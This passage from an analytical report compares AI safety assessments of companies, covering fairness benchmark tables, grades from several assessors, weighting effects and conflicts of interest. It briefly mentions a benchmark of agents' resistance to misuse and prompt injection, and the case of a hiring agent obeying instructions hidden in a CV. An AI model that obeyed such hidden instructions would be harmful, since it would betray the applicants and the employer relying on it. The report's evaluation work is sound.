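| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The two tests give very different results. GPT-5.5 scores almost perfectly on BBQ but ranks second from the bottom on TrustLLM. For seven of the eight models, fairness was the lowest of TrustLLM's six scores. This might mean that the models are unfair, or only that the fairness questions are harder than the others.

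Gemini's zero on BBQ is almost certainly not a real result. BBQ is one of five tests in its set, and the Institute's reported average for Gemini, 0.87, is the average of the other four. A missing result probably appeared as a zero, which a reviewer could have misread as Google's model failing every question.

Fairness could also have only a small effect on the grades. BBQ is one of five tests in its indicator, which is one of nine indicators in its domain, which is one of six domains. If the tests, indicators and domains were weighted equally at each level, BBQ and TrustLLM's fairness score would together make up about 0.7 percent of a company's overall grade.

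Product security gets only slightly more attention. The Institute's evidence includes a test of how well AI agents resist misuse and prompt injection, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, while Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral's models all scored about 90. The Institute also considers whether companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their models' behaviour. Google does, for example, but xAI's programme covers only conventional security bugs.

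Stelling and colleagues scored how precisely each framework describes its security measures against theft. Amazon scored 74 percent because it gave nearly three pages of detail, and xAI scored zero because it stated only that it had appropriate standards. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this information.

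The logistics company would therefore learn little from these assessments about which hiring agent to buy. Anthropic's C+ might be a reason to trust the maker of the underlying model a little more than a rival with an F, but the grade would not show whether the agent ranks applicants over 50 fairly or obeys instructions hidden in a CV.

### How far to trust the assessors

The three scored assessments agree on the highest scorers but less on the rest. The figures for the White House study are derived from its table.

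| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | F | Did not sign |

Microsoft scores lower than Meta in SaferAI's assessment but higher in the one by Wang and colleagues. SaferAI considered only Microsoft's frontier framework and not its other rules on AI, while Wang and colleagues accepted evidence from any document a company had published. Meta also scored better with SaferAI because its framework describes in detail how a catastrophe could happen.

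The agreement on Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks because the assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for them, although the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. Three people from SaferAI helped write the Oxford memo. One of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote SaferAI's scoring and led the earlier paper that its criteria come from. If that paper left out something important, several assessments may have left it out too.

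SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that then came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for their scores, so readers can check whether they were generous. It would still have been better to let somebody else score G42.

Small gaps between companies' scores mean very little. If SaferAI's 65 criteria all had the same weight, raising a company from 25 to 50 percent on one of them would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Weights also affect the White House study, which counts all 30 indicators equally. Counting each of the eight commitments equally instead would lower the average from 52 to 48 percent.

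The Future of Life Institute has the most obvious interest in the result, because it campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. A company with excellent safeguards could still lose marks on both.

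These two indicators are only a small part of the index, and the evidence behind the grades is public. A more serious problem is that the Institute lets reviewers decide how much each indicator matters and keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers cannot tell whether all the reviewers gave Meta a D in a domain or some gave it a B and others an F.

All of the assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee, but the company still did not act on its two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing xAI, which promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

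Assessments can also underrate a company, since one with strong private safeguards and a short public document would get a low score. SaferAI argues that companies should publish their safeguards anyway, which is fair for a risk limit but less so for the details of a security system.

Companies can correct some errors in these assessments by answering the assessors' questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai filled in the Institute's survey. xAI did not, although it had done so for earlier editions.

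Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept their White House promises, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of them. They seem right about Salesforce, which took credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws without stating that the scheme covered its AI. Meta had a better case. It said it had shared information about risks by publishing its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public documents. The commitments were so vague that Meta's reading was at least possible. Anthropic made checking easier by publishing a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments next to what it has done about it.
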